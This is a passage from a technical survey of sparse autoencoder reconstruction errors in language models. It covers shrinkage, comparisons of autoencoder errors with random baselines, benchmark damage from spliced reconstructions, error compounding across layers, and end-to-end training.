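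Normalisation fully removes the effect of shrinking the residual stream only after the last layer, where the final normalisation is the only step before the logits. Earlier in the model, the next block receives the same normalised input and produces the same output $u$, but adds it to a residual stream that is too short. If the original stream $x$ has shrunk to $0.8x$, the sum is $0.8x + u$ instead of $x + u$. This gives $u$ 25 per cent more weight relative to $x$, which normalising the sum cannot correct. The following block then receives a vector with a slightly different direction, so its output can change.

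Wang and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. Layer normalisation removes any small change in the length of its input, but the residual stream carries that change past the block unaltered.

How well the final normalisation protects against shrinkage depends on how much the later layers add. Suppose $x$ and $u$ are at right angles, $u$ stays the same, and the normalisation only rescales their sum. If $u$ is a tenth as long as $x$, rescaling removes about 98 per cent of the squared error, measured relative to the squared length of the sum. If they are equally long, it removes only 39 per cent. Shrinkage should therefore do less harm near the end of the model than near the beginning. An autoencoder on the output of a single block is even less protected, because shrinking that output immediately changes its weight in the residual stream.

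Researchers measure shrinkage by asking how much they would have to stretch all reconstructions to minimise the squared error. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the *relative reconstruction bias* $\gamma$ so that the best factor is $1/\gamma$. Solving for it gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}.$$

A value of $\gamma$ below 1 indicates shrinkage. An imperfect reconstruction is usually shorter than the original even without this bias, so comparing average lengths would not be enough. For example, if $(3, 1)$ is reconstructed as $(3, 0)$, the reconstruction is shorter, but rescaling it would only increase the error, so $\gamma$ is 1. In experiments on a one-layer model, standard ReLU autoencoders had values below 1, and the bias grew with the L1 penalty. Gated autoencoders had values close to 1.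 *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports values of about 0.98 for autoencoders on a chess model and 0.80 for those on an Othello model.

In practice, the L1 penalty shrinks some latents by a larger proportion than others. In the simplest case, where the latents' directions are at right angles, it subtracts the same amount from every active latent. For example, subtracting 0.3 from latents with correct values of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 gives 2.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The largest loses a tenth of its value and the smallest loses three quarters, so the direction of the reconstruction changes as well as its length. Here $\gamma$ is 0.88, but even the best rescaling leaves 44 per cent of the squared error, and layer normalisation cannot restore the latents' correct relative sizes.

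This helps reconcile shrinkage with the advantage of TopK. If ReLU errors were mostly errors of overall length, ReLU autoencoders should do less damage than TopK at equal MSE, but Gao and colleagues found that they do more. To test for shrinkage, they re-optimised the values of the active latents. This improved both MSE and cross-entropy but closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so the choice of latents must also account for some of the difference.

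## Are autoencoder errors more harmful than random errors of the same size?

A model is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others, so an autoencoder's errors may do more or less harm than random errors of the same length. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared the two on GPT-2 small and found that the autoencoders' errors changed the predictions two to four times as much. The result puzzled researchers because it suggested that autoencoders lose exactly the information the model's predictions depend on. How worrying this is depends largely on how one defines a random error.

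### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee used published autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, each with 32 latents per dimension, or about 25,000 latents. The test text was 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about two million tokens in total.

1. At every position, compute the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and record the distance between them, $\varepsilon = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert$.
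2. Splice in $\hat{x}$ at every position and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions.
3. At every position, draw a vector from a distribution that favours no direction, scale it to length $\varepsilon$ and add it to $x$. Splice in these random points instead and measure the KL divergence again.
4. Divide the first KL divergence by the second.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the autoencoder's errors are no worse than random ones. In the residual stream, the ratio was between 2.2 and 4.5, depending on the layer, and the loss increase was two to four times as large as with random errors. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few tokens with very large values can't account for the difference.

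For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee expected a smaller gap because replacing one block's output changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream. But that should reduce the damage from random errors too, so it doesn't explain why the ratio is lower.

Shrinkage was an obvious possible cause, since these autoencoders had an L1 penalty. To test this, Gurnee rescaled each original activation to the length of its reconstruction, keeping its direction unchanged. The KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions to the original length made the KL divergence slightly higher.

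These two controls rule out an error in the reconstruction's overall length as the explanation, but not uneven shrinkage across latents, which also changes the reconstruction's direction. A commenter on the post raised this point and suggested fine-tuning the autoencoders to correct each latent's scale. Gurnee agreed that uneven shrinkage was the more likely reason such fine-tuning helps.

The gap may also arise because an autoencoder makes similar mistakes throughout a passage, so their effects add up, while independent random errors partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at position 32 only and measured the KL divergence at that position and later ones, over 16,000 passages. The divergence was smaller overall, but at positions 32 and 33 it was still more than twice as large for the reconstruction as for a random error, except at position 33 for the last layer. The gap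 therefore occurs even when errors can't accumulate across positions.

The gap in KL between reconstructions and random errors varies widely from token to token. For several tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random errors at layer 6, each the same length as the reconstruction error, and compared their KL values with that of the reconstruction. Many reconstructions had about the same KL as a typical random error, but many others had a far higher KL. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too.

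Across all tokens, the gap had almost no correlation with token frequency. The tokens with the largest average gaps do look rare, but Gurnee thinks this is mostly noise rather than a sign that the autoencoder had seen too few examples of them. An average over five occurrences varies a lot by chance, so rare tokens will fill both the top and the bottom of any such list.

The experiment shows that the errors are systematic, since they do more damage than errors of the same size in random directions, but it does not identify the cause. Gurnee listed several candidates, including insufficient training, features that a sum of directions can't represent, and features active on so many tokens that the L1 penalty discourages the autoencoder from including them. For example, GPT-2's representation of position in the text occupies about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing position alone accurately could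 require about 20 active latents.

One reader repeated the comparison on attention and feed-forward outputs in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, with partly conflicting results. At GPT-2's first attention block, random perturbations caused a KL divergence of apparently about 2.6 nats, compared with 0.46 for the reconstruction. But the reader had matched the random vectors to the reconstructions by their angle to the original activation, not by their distance from it, and the angle at that block was large. The reader thought both results could be correct, because reconstructions might do less damage than random errors when the errors are large and more when they are small. In that case, no single ratio between the two would hold for a given model.

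### Why random errors may be unusually harmless

Gurnee also listed the possibility that the baseline was flawed. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but nearly all activations lie within a 500-dimensional subspace, and the model mostly ignores the other 500 dimensions. About half of a random error's squared length then falls in dimensions that don't matter. An autoencoder's error will lie mostly within the subspace that matters, because it comes from reconstructing real activations.

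If a model is equally sensitive to $m$ of its $d$ dimensions and insensitive to the rest, the quadratic approximation for small errors implies that an error confined to those $m$ dimensions does $d/m$ times as much damage as a random error of the same length. In the example, this ratio is 2. For the ratio to be 4.5, the model would have to be insensitive to 78 per cent of its dimensions.

GPT-2 small's greater sensitivity to some directions could plausibly explain the extra harm. Given the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues measured, errors confined to the sensitive directions would do about 43 times as much damage as random ones at layer 3, and about 6 times as much at layer 11. Gurnee's ratios are lower, so the autoencoders' errors would only need to fall in the sensitive directions more than random errors do.

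A fairer baseline would use random errors that vary in the same directions as real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tried this by generating artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moving the original activation $x$ towards them. Lee and Heimersheim later found that this method is flawed because moving from $x$ towards a target $t$ adds a multiple of $t - x$, which removes part of $x$ as well as adding something new. They avoid this by using the difference between two activations that are both unrelated to $x$, which they call a "mixture" direction.

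The table compares mixtures with the other kinds of perturbation they tested at layer 6.

| Perturbation | Direction | Average change in predictions at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | No preferred direction | Smallest |
| Artificial mixture | One artificial activation minus another | Larger than isotropic |
| Real mixture | One unrelated real activation minus another | About the same as artificial mixture |
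| Artificial difference | An artificial activation minus the original | Larger than artificial mixture |
| Real difference | An unrelated real activation minus the original | Larger than real mixture and artificial difference |

Removing part of the original activation therefore does extra damage. Lee and Heimersheim connect this with an earlier finding by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that setting a latent to zero affects the model much more than doubling its value, even though both changes move the activation equally far, in opposite directions.

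The effect of a mixture baseline is easy to write down. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the difference between two independent draws has covariance $2\Sigma$, so it varies most where real activations do. With $F$ as the sensitivity matrix from the quadratic approximation, the expected damage from errors of length $\varepsilon$ is roughly

$$\text{isotropic: } \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{d}, \qquad \text{mixture: } \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

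The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The isotropic formula contains the plain average of the model's sensitivity over all directions, while the mixture formula weights each direction by its variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 and a sensitivity of 10, and a second has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. The plain average is 5.5 and the weighted average is 9.1, so the mixture error does about 1.7 times as much damage.

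### Does the gap disappear?

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison and confirmed that reconstructions change the predictions much more than isotropic errors of the same length. Mixture errors generally gave a KL divergence closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for autoencoders with a range of L0 values, but the match varied considerably at other layers.

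Lee and Heimersheim find that a matched baseline removes the excess at layer 6 and reduces it in general, but differences between layers remain. They list these differences as an open question, and don't know whether the baseline, the autoencoders or some peculiarity of GPT-2's layers is responsible. Their abstract describes the errors as "no longer pathologically high". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites the work as evidence that the effect disappears, which is a stronger claim than the results by layer support.

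The mixture baseline is not a perfect match either. Lee and Heimersheim chose it partly because autoencoder errors do not necessarily involve the original activation, but on average they do. If no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e\cdot\hat{x}] = 0$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{x}-x)\cdot x] = -\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e\rVert^2.$$

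Splicing in a reconstruction therefore removes part of the original activation, which a mixture error does not do on average. Gurnee's control suggests that shortening an activation is nearly harmless by itself, but the shortening may matter more when the splice also adds a component in another direction.

Massive activations also complicate any baseline that uses the covariance. If the covariance includes the first token of each passage, nearly all artificial mixtures in GPT-2's middle layer would point along the dominant direction, but fewer than 2 per cent of real mixtures would, since both activations usually come from later positions. Real and artificial mixtures gave similar results, which is some evidence that this problem did not cause the findings.

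Even where the gap to mixture errors closes, the autoencoder's errors are about as harmful as arbitrary variation between activations. A method that lost only irrelevant detail would do much less damage. Gurnee proposed, as a standard evaluation, reporting the KL divergence for random errors alongside that for reconstructions. This would be more informative with a mixture baseline, because the isotropic ratio also depends on how much of the activation space has little or no effect on the model's output.

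### Activation plateaus

Random errors could also be harmless because the model actively suppresses them. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small. They perturbed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position of ten-token texts, and measured the effect on the predictions. They compared the effect of perturbing real activations in random directions with the effect of doing the same to artificial activations with the same mean and covariance.

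Perturbing an artificial activation raised the KL divergence immediately. Perturbing a real one barely changed the divergence until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees, after which it rose quickly. The flat region has been called an *activation plateau*. These plateaus are wide, since a turn of 40 degrees at constant length moves an activation by 68 per cent of its own length. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that such regions are much larger than a network's polytopes, which are the regions where its feed-forward blocks act as a single linear function.

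Heimersheim and Mendel explain the plateaus through superposition. A model that stores perhaps 20,000 features in a few hundred dimensions, with only about 100 active at a time, needs to filter out the slight interference between them. A random perturbation changes thousands of features by a tiny amount each, so the model can filter it out too. The same total change concentrated in a few features would exceed the threshold for filtering. They acknowledge that the plateaus may instead arise because GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

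Another commenter on the post proposed a more favourable reading of Gurnee's result, based on the error-correction account. If an autoencoder has learned the directions the model uses but gets their values slightly wrong, its errors would lie along a few important directions, where the model can't filter them out. The excess damage would then be a sign that the autoencoder has learned the right directions.

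Gurnee replied that this theory predicts large excess damage on every token, whereas many reconstructions did no more damage than a typical random error. The commenter also suggested a direct test: change the values of the active latents slightly and check whether this does more damage than a random error of the same length.

A related experiment by Lee and Heimersheim gives the theory only partial support. They perturbed activations along the directions of latents that were not active in the passage. For every autoencoder, these perturbations affected the predictions more than isotropic ones did, as the theory implies. But some had more effect than the artificial mixtures and some had less, depending on the type of autoencoder and its L0. Latents from sparser autoencoders had more effect, but perhaps only because their directions lie closer to those in which activations vary most.

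An activation built from latents also does not necessarily behave like a real one. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues constructed artificial activations in two main ways. In the simpler one, they replaced each active latent of a real activation with another that is active about equally often. In the more complex one, they also preserved the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

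They then moved real activations towards different targets and recorded the distance at which the final layer's output changed fastest. The average distance, converted from their step counts, was 20.6 for real targets, 21.7 for the elaborate combinations, 24.8 for the simple ones and 26.2 for random vectors with matched covariance. The model therefore responds to relationships between latents as well as to the latents themselves. The elaborate combinations had an advantage partly because they were closer to the starting activation.

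Even the elaborate combinations had weaker plateaus around them than real activations did. Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether passing any activation through an autoencoder destroys its plateau, which could have explained the difference, and found that reconstruction error contributed very little. This is reassuring for reconstructions, but the test covered only one early layer and texts of ten tokens.

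### What the errors contain

The comparisons with random errors treat the autoencoder's error as a single vector. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined how much of this error can be predicted from the activation. They studied published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding the first 200 positions of each passage. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

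The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation. It explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation between tokens, and more than 90 per cent in the paper's headline figure. Predictions from token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss were much worse, except that token identity did better than the activation in the first few layers.

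The second regression predicts the error vector by finding the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ is closest to $e$. It explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the autoencoder, and the figure in the abstract is about half. For example, if an autoencoder reconstructs the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional activation exactly but never represents the third, its error is $(0, 0, x_3)$. This is a linear function of $x$, so the regression would predict it perfectly. Errors from latents that activate when they shouldn't are much harder to predict this way.

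Shrinkage alone does not explain why the regression could predict the errors. The reconstructions from the Gemma autoencoders were about 10 per cent shorter than the originals, and shrinkage does produce predictable error, since an error of $0.1x$ is a linear function of $x$. But if the regression had found only shrinkage, its predictions would have had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activation, and the measured value was about 0.5.

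Engels and colleagues tested whether wider autoencoders fix the failures of narrower ones by comparing their errors token by token, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and an L0 of about 60. Multiplying a narrower autoencoder's squared errors by a single constant predicted those of a wider one well, though less well as the difference in width grew. The wider autoencoders had smaller errors but mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

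Widening the dictionary mainly reduced the linearly predictable part of the error. The rest, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when L0 was fixed. One proposed explanation is that the linear part consists largely of features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, while the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors the autoencoder introduces. If so, wider dictionaries alone would leave substantial error.

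They tested this by training a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the predicted direction but modest. With the same dictionary, a better method of choosing the active latents and their values reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but barely affected the nonlinear part. Poor encoding is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

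When Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts of the autoencoder's error back in turn, each affected the loss roughly in proportion to its size, whether measured by length or by variance explained. If errors introduced by the autoencoder were unusually harmful, the nonlinear part should have accounted for more than its share of the loss increase. This test doesn't compare either part with isotropic random noise, so both could still be more harmful than noise of the same length.

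Even if the damage is proportional on average, it can still be severe on a particular task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man lost are". Removing the residual stream errors from the circuit, leaving only the latents' contribution, eliminated the model's performance on the task. Restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers recovered it completely. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors carry intermediate results that the model spreads over several layers, which would be hard for an autoencoder trained on a single layer to represent.

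## Where does a low-error autoencoder still damage the model?

The average loss increase can be small when splicing in the autoencoder does slight harm on every token or severe harm on a few. Suppose splicing raises the loss by 3 nats on 1 per cent of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average increase is $0.01 \times 3 = 0.03$ nats, lower than any in the results above for ordinary residual stream autoencoders. But on the affected tokens, a 3-nat increase reduces a probability of 0.5 for the correct token to 0.025.

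Delisle and Tan measured a loss increase of 0.089 nats for one autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B. This could mean that loss rose by 0.089 nats on every token, or that it rose by 3 nats on 3 per cent of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Improvements on some tokens can also cancel out damage on others. If loss rose by 3 nats on 1 per cent of tokens and fell by 0.03 nats on the other 99 per cent, the average change would be almost zero. KL divergence can't cancel across tokens in this way, but it is still an average, and so is squared error. Reporting the share of tokens whose loss rises by more than 1 nat would help, and it takes almost no extra computation because splicing already produces a loss for every token.

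A few tokens can matter a great deal because tests of ability often depend on a single prediction. A multiple-choice question may take 200 tokens to state and one to answer. If splicing in the autoencoder raised the loss by 3 nats on every answer token and nowhere else, the average loss over the whole text would rise by only 0.015 nats.

### Wrong answers on benchmarks

In 2024, researchers tested published autoencoders for GPT-2 small on Lambada, a collection of passages whose final word the model has to predict. The intact model answered 26.6 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, one layer at a time. This barely lowered the accuracy at early layers but lowered it appreciably at late ones.

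Splicing in the autoencoder at layer 10 or layer 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower at layer 11. An earlier evaluation of the same autoencoders on ordinary web text had found a slightly lower loss at layer 11 than at layer 10.

The researchers also sorted the questions into four groups: those the model got right with and without the splice, wrong both times, right only without it, and right only with it. Squared error and loss increase had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, so neither measure could predict which correct answers the model would lose. This is probably partly because both were averaged over the whole passage, while the answer depends on the prediction at the end. The squared errors were also not normalised, so this experiment doesn't prove that the reconstructions were accurate.

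Even the probability of the correct word did not always predict whether the model would answer correctly. On some questions the model switched to the correct answer although that answer's probability had fallen, because the words previously ranked above it fell further. The effect on a given question also varied between layers, with a splice raising the correct answer's probability at one layer and lowering it at another. Gurnee found more consistency across layers, but he measured KL divergence, which counts a change in either direction as damage.

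Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested larger models on three standard benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with an autoencoder spliced in. The TruthfulQA scores are for the multiple-choice version with one correct answer.

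| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 → 44.2 | 55.0 → 50.9 | 24.1 → 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 → 64.2 | 61.2 → 58.3 | 30.5 → 27.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 → 70.9 | 65.3 → 61.0 | 33.8 → 30.2 |

The standard errors are about 0.4 points for MMLU, 0.5 for HellaSwag and 1.5 to 1.7 for TruthfulQA, so the drops on MMLU and HellaSwag are unlikely to be due to chance, but each drop on TruthfulQA could be.

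Some of these falls are larger than they look. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so Gemma-2-2B lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The 27-billion-parameter model with an autoencoder spliced in did no better on HellaSwag than the intact model a third its size. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 70.9 per cent against 70.0.

The damage also depends on the benchmark. Gemma-2-9B lost almost five times as many points as Gemma-2-27B on MMLU, but no more on HellaSwag. Each spliced model has only one average loss increase on a given body of text, and no single number could predict both results.

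The average loss increases were probably modest. In other experiments on Gemma 2 autoencoders, Chen and colleagues adapted the model to its autoencoder, which removed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss increase and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats, so the increases before adaptation must have been below about 0.4 nats. But the benchmark results don't include reconstruction errors, so they are evidence of damage at a modest loss increase, not at a low squared error. No comparable benchmark test of a spliced model seems to have appeared in 2026.

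### Losing the information for one task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task for which researchers already knew roughly how GPT-2 small works. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Performance is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and it averages about 3.3 over many such sentences.

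Earlier work had identified the attention heads that solve the task. Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations in groups of these heads with reconstructions and divided the resulting logit difference by the original one. A score of 1 means the reconstructions are sufficient for the task. Autoencoders trained on sentences of this form scored well, but those trained on general web text did not.

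The task does not need many directions. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built reconstructions from labelled sentences by adding three vectors to the mean activation: one for the indirect object, one for the repeated name and one for the order in which the names appear. The vector for "Mary" as indirect object, for example, is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{indirect object is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

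These reconstructions were sufficient, so three well-chosen directions can carry the information that the general autoencoders lost, even though most of those autoencoders had 2 to 12 active latents.

The general autoencoders did not have low error, though. They recovered only 40 to 90 per cent of the loss on web text, measured against mean ablation, and between 20 and 90 per cent of their latents almost never activated. Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively and think that better ones are possible. The sparser autoencoders generally did better on the task, even when they recovered less of the loss on web text, so a researcher who chose by loss recovered could have picked a worse autoencoder for the task.

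Makelov and colleagues also tested the reconstruction error by replacing each activation with the mean plus the error, $\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. If the error contains nothing relevant to the task, the model should do as badly as it does with the mean alone. For example, if mean ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3 and adding the error raises it to 1.8, the error restores half of what ablation removed. The general autoencoders did poorly on this test too, so their errors still contained information about the names.

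### Text unlike the training text

The GPT-2 autoencoders in the Lambada test had trained on passages of 128 tokens. When the same researchers ran them on 1,024-token passages of web text, the results were normal up to position 128, but then the squared error, the number of active latents and the added loss all rose steeply, especially in the early layers. The last layer's autoencoder worked well up to about position 200, while the first layer's was reliable only up to position 128.

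In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences and then fills in a missing noun in the next one. Intact GPT-2 small answered 41.9 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. Splicing in a reconstruction at an early layer reduced its accuracy to almost zero, while at late layers about two thirds of the original accuracy remained. On Lambada, only the early-layer reconstructions were nearly harmless.

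Squared error rose along with the damage, so measuring it on long passages would have revealed the problem. Neither squared error nor the loss increase would have revealed it on 128-token passages, so it would be a mistake to evaluate an autoencoder only at that length and then use it on longer passages.

How GPT-2 represents position is one likely cause. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and an autoencoder trained on 128 positions was trained without the vectors for the other 896. The researchers think this explains most of the failure at the first layer, where the activation is the sum of the two vectors. They doubt it explains the failure at later layers, where activations have about ten times the norm. Unusual norms can't be the reason either, since activations at late positions had only slightly smaller norms than those at early ones.

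*Llama Scope* (2024) reports a much milder effect for its Llama-3.1-8B autoencoders, trained on documents of up to 1,024 tokens. On 166 documents of 8,192 tokens, the squared error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. Llama models do not add position vectors to the residual stream, which may help. But the test on long documents measured only squared error and sparsity, so the damage to the model could have risen by more or less than 12 per cent.

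An autoencoder can raise the loss less on unfamiliar text. *Llama Scope* reports that one autoencoder at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 nats in the original model but by only 0.090 in the instruction-tuned version, on chat conversations. *Llama Scope* notes that the smaller increase may just mean that predictions in chats are less sensitive to errors. Autoencoders for Gemma 2 raised the loss least on a set of mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because their training text was mostly English. The average increase over mixed text therefore depends on how much of each kind the mixture contains.

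Sometimes a difference between autoencoders shows up clearly in squared error but only slightly in the loss increase. On conversations by an instruction-tuned model, the Gemma 2 autoencoders raised the loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on that model, but they compared less favourably in squared error. The developers suggest that instruction tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a researcher interested in those features should pay more attention to squared error.

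### Several autoencoders at once

A researcher needs autoencoders at several layers of the same model to trace how latents at one layer affect latents at another. Chen and colleagues spliced several of the *Llama Scope* autoencoders, each with 50 active latents, into Llama-3.1-8B at once. The table compares the total loss with a rough estimate made by adding up the damage from each autoencoder.

| Spliced layers | Total loss | Estimate if damage adds up |
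|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 30 | 3.55 nats | 3.2 nats |
| 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 | almost 10 nats | 3.5 nats |
| Every fourth layer from 4 to 28 (seven in all) | 7.83 nats | 3.9 nats |

The estimate starts from the 2.73 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for the intact model on Wikipedia and adds 0.162 nats for each autoencoder, the figure *Llama Scope* reports for layer 15. The evaluation texts differ, and some layers may do more damage than layer 15, but neither difference is likely to explain a loss of almost 10 nats. Chen and colleagues describe that loss as worse than that of a unigram model, which predicts from overall token frequencies alone.

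Splicing in seven autoencoders did less damage than splicing in five, so the damage doesn't depend only on the number of splices. Layer 30 is in the set of five and not in the set of seven, but it is also in the set of three, which did the least damage. The start-of-text token may contribute, because the *Llama Scope* autoencoders did not train on it and Llama's massive activations occur there. Keeping the original activation at that token would be a simple way to test this. These results measure loss rather than reconstruction error, so they don't show how accurate each autoencoder was.

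A short derivation shows how errors pass from one autoencoder to the next. Let $x_1$ be the activation at the first spliced layer, and let $x_2 = g(x_1)$ be the activation at the second, where $g$ stands for the layers in between. The first splice passes on $x_1 - e_1$ instead of $x_1$. If $e_1$ is small, the second autoencoder receives about $x_2 - Ge_1$, where $G$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. It reconstructs this input with an error $e_2'$ of its own, so the total error after the second splice is

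$$x_2 - \hat{x}_2' \approx G e_1 + e_2'.$$

The first term is the old error after passing through the layers in between. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so much of the old error can survive. The second term is the new error, which may be larger than usual because the autoencoder did not train on disturbed activations. The third autoencoder then receives the sum of both.

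The researchers who ran the Lambada test measured the new error in GPT-2 small by splicing in a reconstruction at one layer, running the later layers, and giving the disturbed activations to those layers' autoencoders. Splicing at an early layer tended to raise the squared error of the later autoencoders. The rise at layer 9 was large whichever earlier layer they replaced, and the rise at layer 3 was particularly large after a splice at layer 2. Most splices also increased the number of active latents downstream. They used only the first 100 positions, so excessive context length can't be the cause.

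In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) spliced reconstructions into Gemma-2-9B at four, five or seven layers and measured the effect on the loss. Their residualised autoencoders (ReSAEs) use a fitted linear map, with a constant term, to predict each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer's. Each autoencoder reconstructs only what the map fails to predict. The loss rose by 0.026 to 0.058 nats when every autoencoder received activations from an undisturbed run, but by 0.743 to 1.093 nats when each received activations already altered by the earlier splices.

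Each splice overwrites the entire residual stream, so with undisturbed inputs only the last reconstruction affects the output. The lower figures therefore measure the damage from that reconstruction alone, and the difference comes from earlier errors that disturb later inputs. Ordinary autoencoders at the same layers raised the loss by 1.591 to 2.371 nats when errors could propagate.

Poduval and colleagues also report reconstruction accuracy for autoencoders at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, each with 40 to 320 active latents. Ordinary autoencoders explained 82 to 90 per cent of the variance and ReSAEs 78 to 86 per cent, but with undisturbed inputs the ReSAEs gave a lower loss at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, their loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. When errors could propagate, ReSAEs were better with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary autoencoders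 were better with very few.

Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs preserve more of what later layers use, despite their larger squared error. However, the comparison is not at equal L0, because each ReSAE reconstruction builds on the one before it. The last of four can draw on up to $4 \times 320 = 1{,}280$ active latents, while the last ordinary autoencoder has only 320. This could explain some of the advantage.

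Splicing in several autoencoders together can also raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate increases. Poduval and colleagues subtract the loss increases from splicing at each layer separately from the increase when they splice at all of them. For ordinary autoencoders on Pythia-1.4B, the result was strongly negative, especially with few active latents. This would happen if the autoencoders lose the same information. For example, if two autoencoders omit the same direction, and removing it raises the loss by 0.5 nats, then splicing in both raises the loss by the same 0.5 nats as splicing in either one, because the second has nothing left to remove. A researcher therefore can't predict from single-layer measurements whether a combination will raise the loss by more than their sum, as the Llama losses suggest, or by less.

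### Keeping the error in the circuit

Researchers who trace circuits often prevent errors from building up across layers by keeping the reconstruction error $e$ and passing on $\hat{x} + e$ at each layer. The sum equals the original activation exactly, so the predictions stay the same however many layers have autoencoders. They can then remove one latent, run the later layers and see which other latents and predictions change.

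The disadvantage is that $e$ becomes a part of the circuit that nobody can describe. Suppose a model prefers a plural verb by 2 units of logit difference, of which the latents at one layer contribute 1.2 and the error contributes 0.8. The latents account for 60 per cent of the preference, and the rest is unexplained. Chen and colleagues note that error terms make circuits less interpretable, which is one reason they try to make the model tolerate several reconstructions at once.

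The loss increase is zero by construction, so it can't show how serious this is. To find out, researchers have to remove the error terms, as in the experiment on subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, or test what the error can do without the latents, as Makelov and colleagues did.

A researcher who edits a latent must also choose whether to recompute the error term of a later autoencoder. Suppose the edit changes a later activation in a direction that the later autoencoder can't represent. If she recomputes the error, it includes this change and the model responds fully to the edit, but part of the effect passes through the error term, which has no description. If she keeps the original error, she removes that part of the effect, and the measured effect of the latent may be too small or too large.

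## What changes when the autoencoder is trained on the model's output?

An ordinary autoencoder learns only from activations, so it can use latents to represent variation that doesn't affect the language model's output. *End-to-end training* includes the change in the model's predictions in the training loss. This considerably reduces how much the model's loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations, but the autoencoder can then match the model's output while reconstructing the activations badly.

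### The end-to-end loss and its loophole

At every training step, Braun and colleagues splice the reconstruction into the model, run the later layers and compare the resulting next-token distribution $q$ with the original distribution $p$. The autoencoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(p, q) + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The language model's weights stay fixed. Gradients pass back through the later layers to the autoencoder, which is the only part that learns. (Papers on this method write the two distributions in different orders. For small errors this matters little, because both directions of the KL divergence have the same quadratic approximation.)

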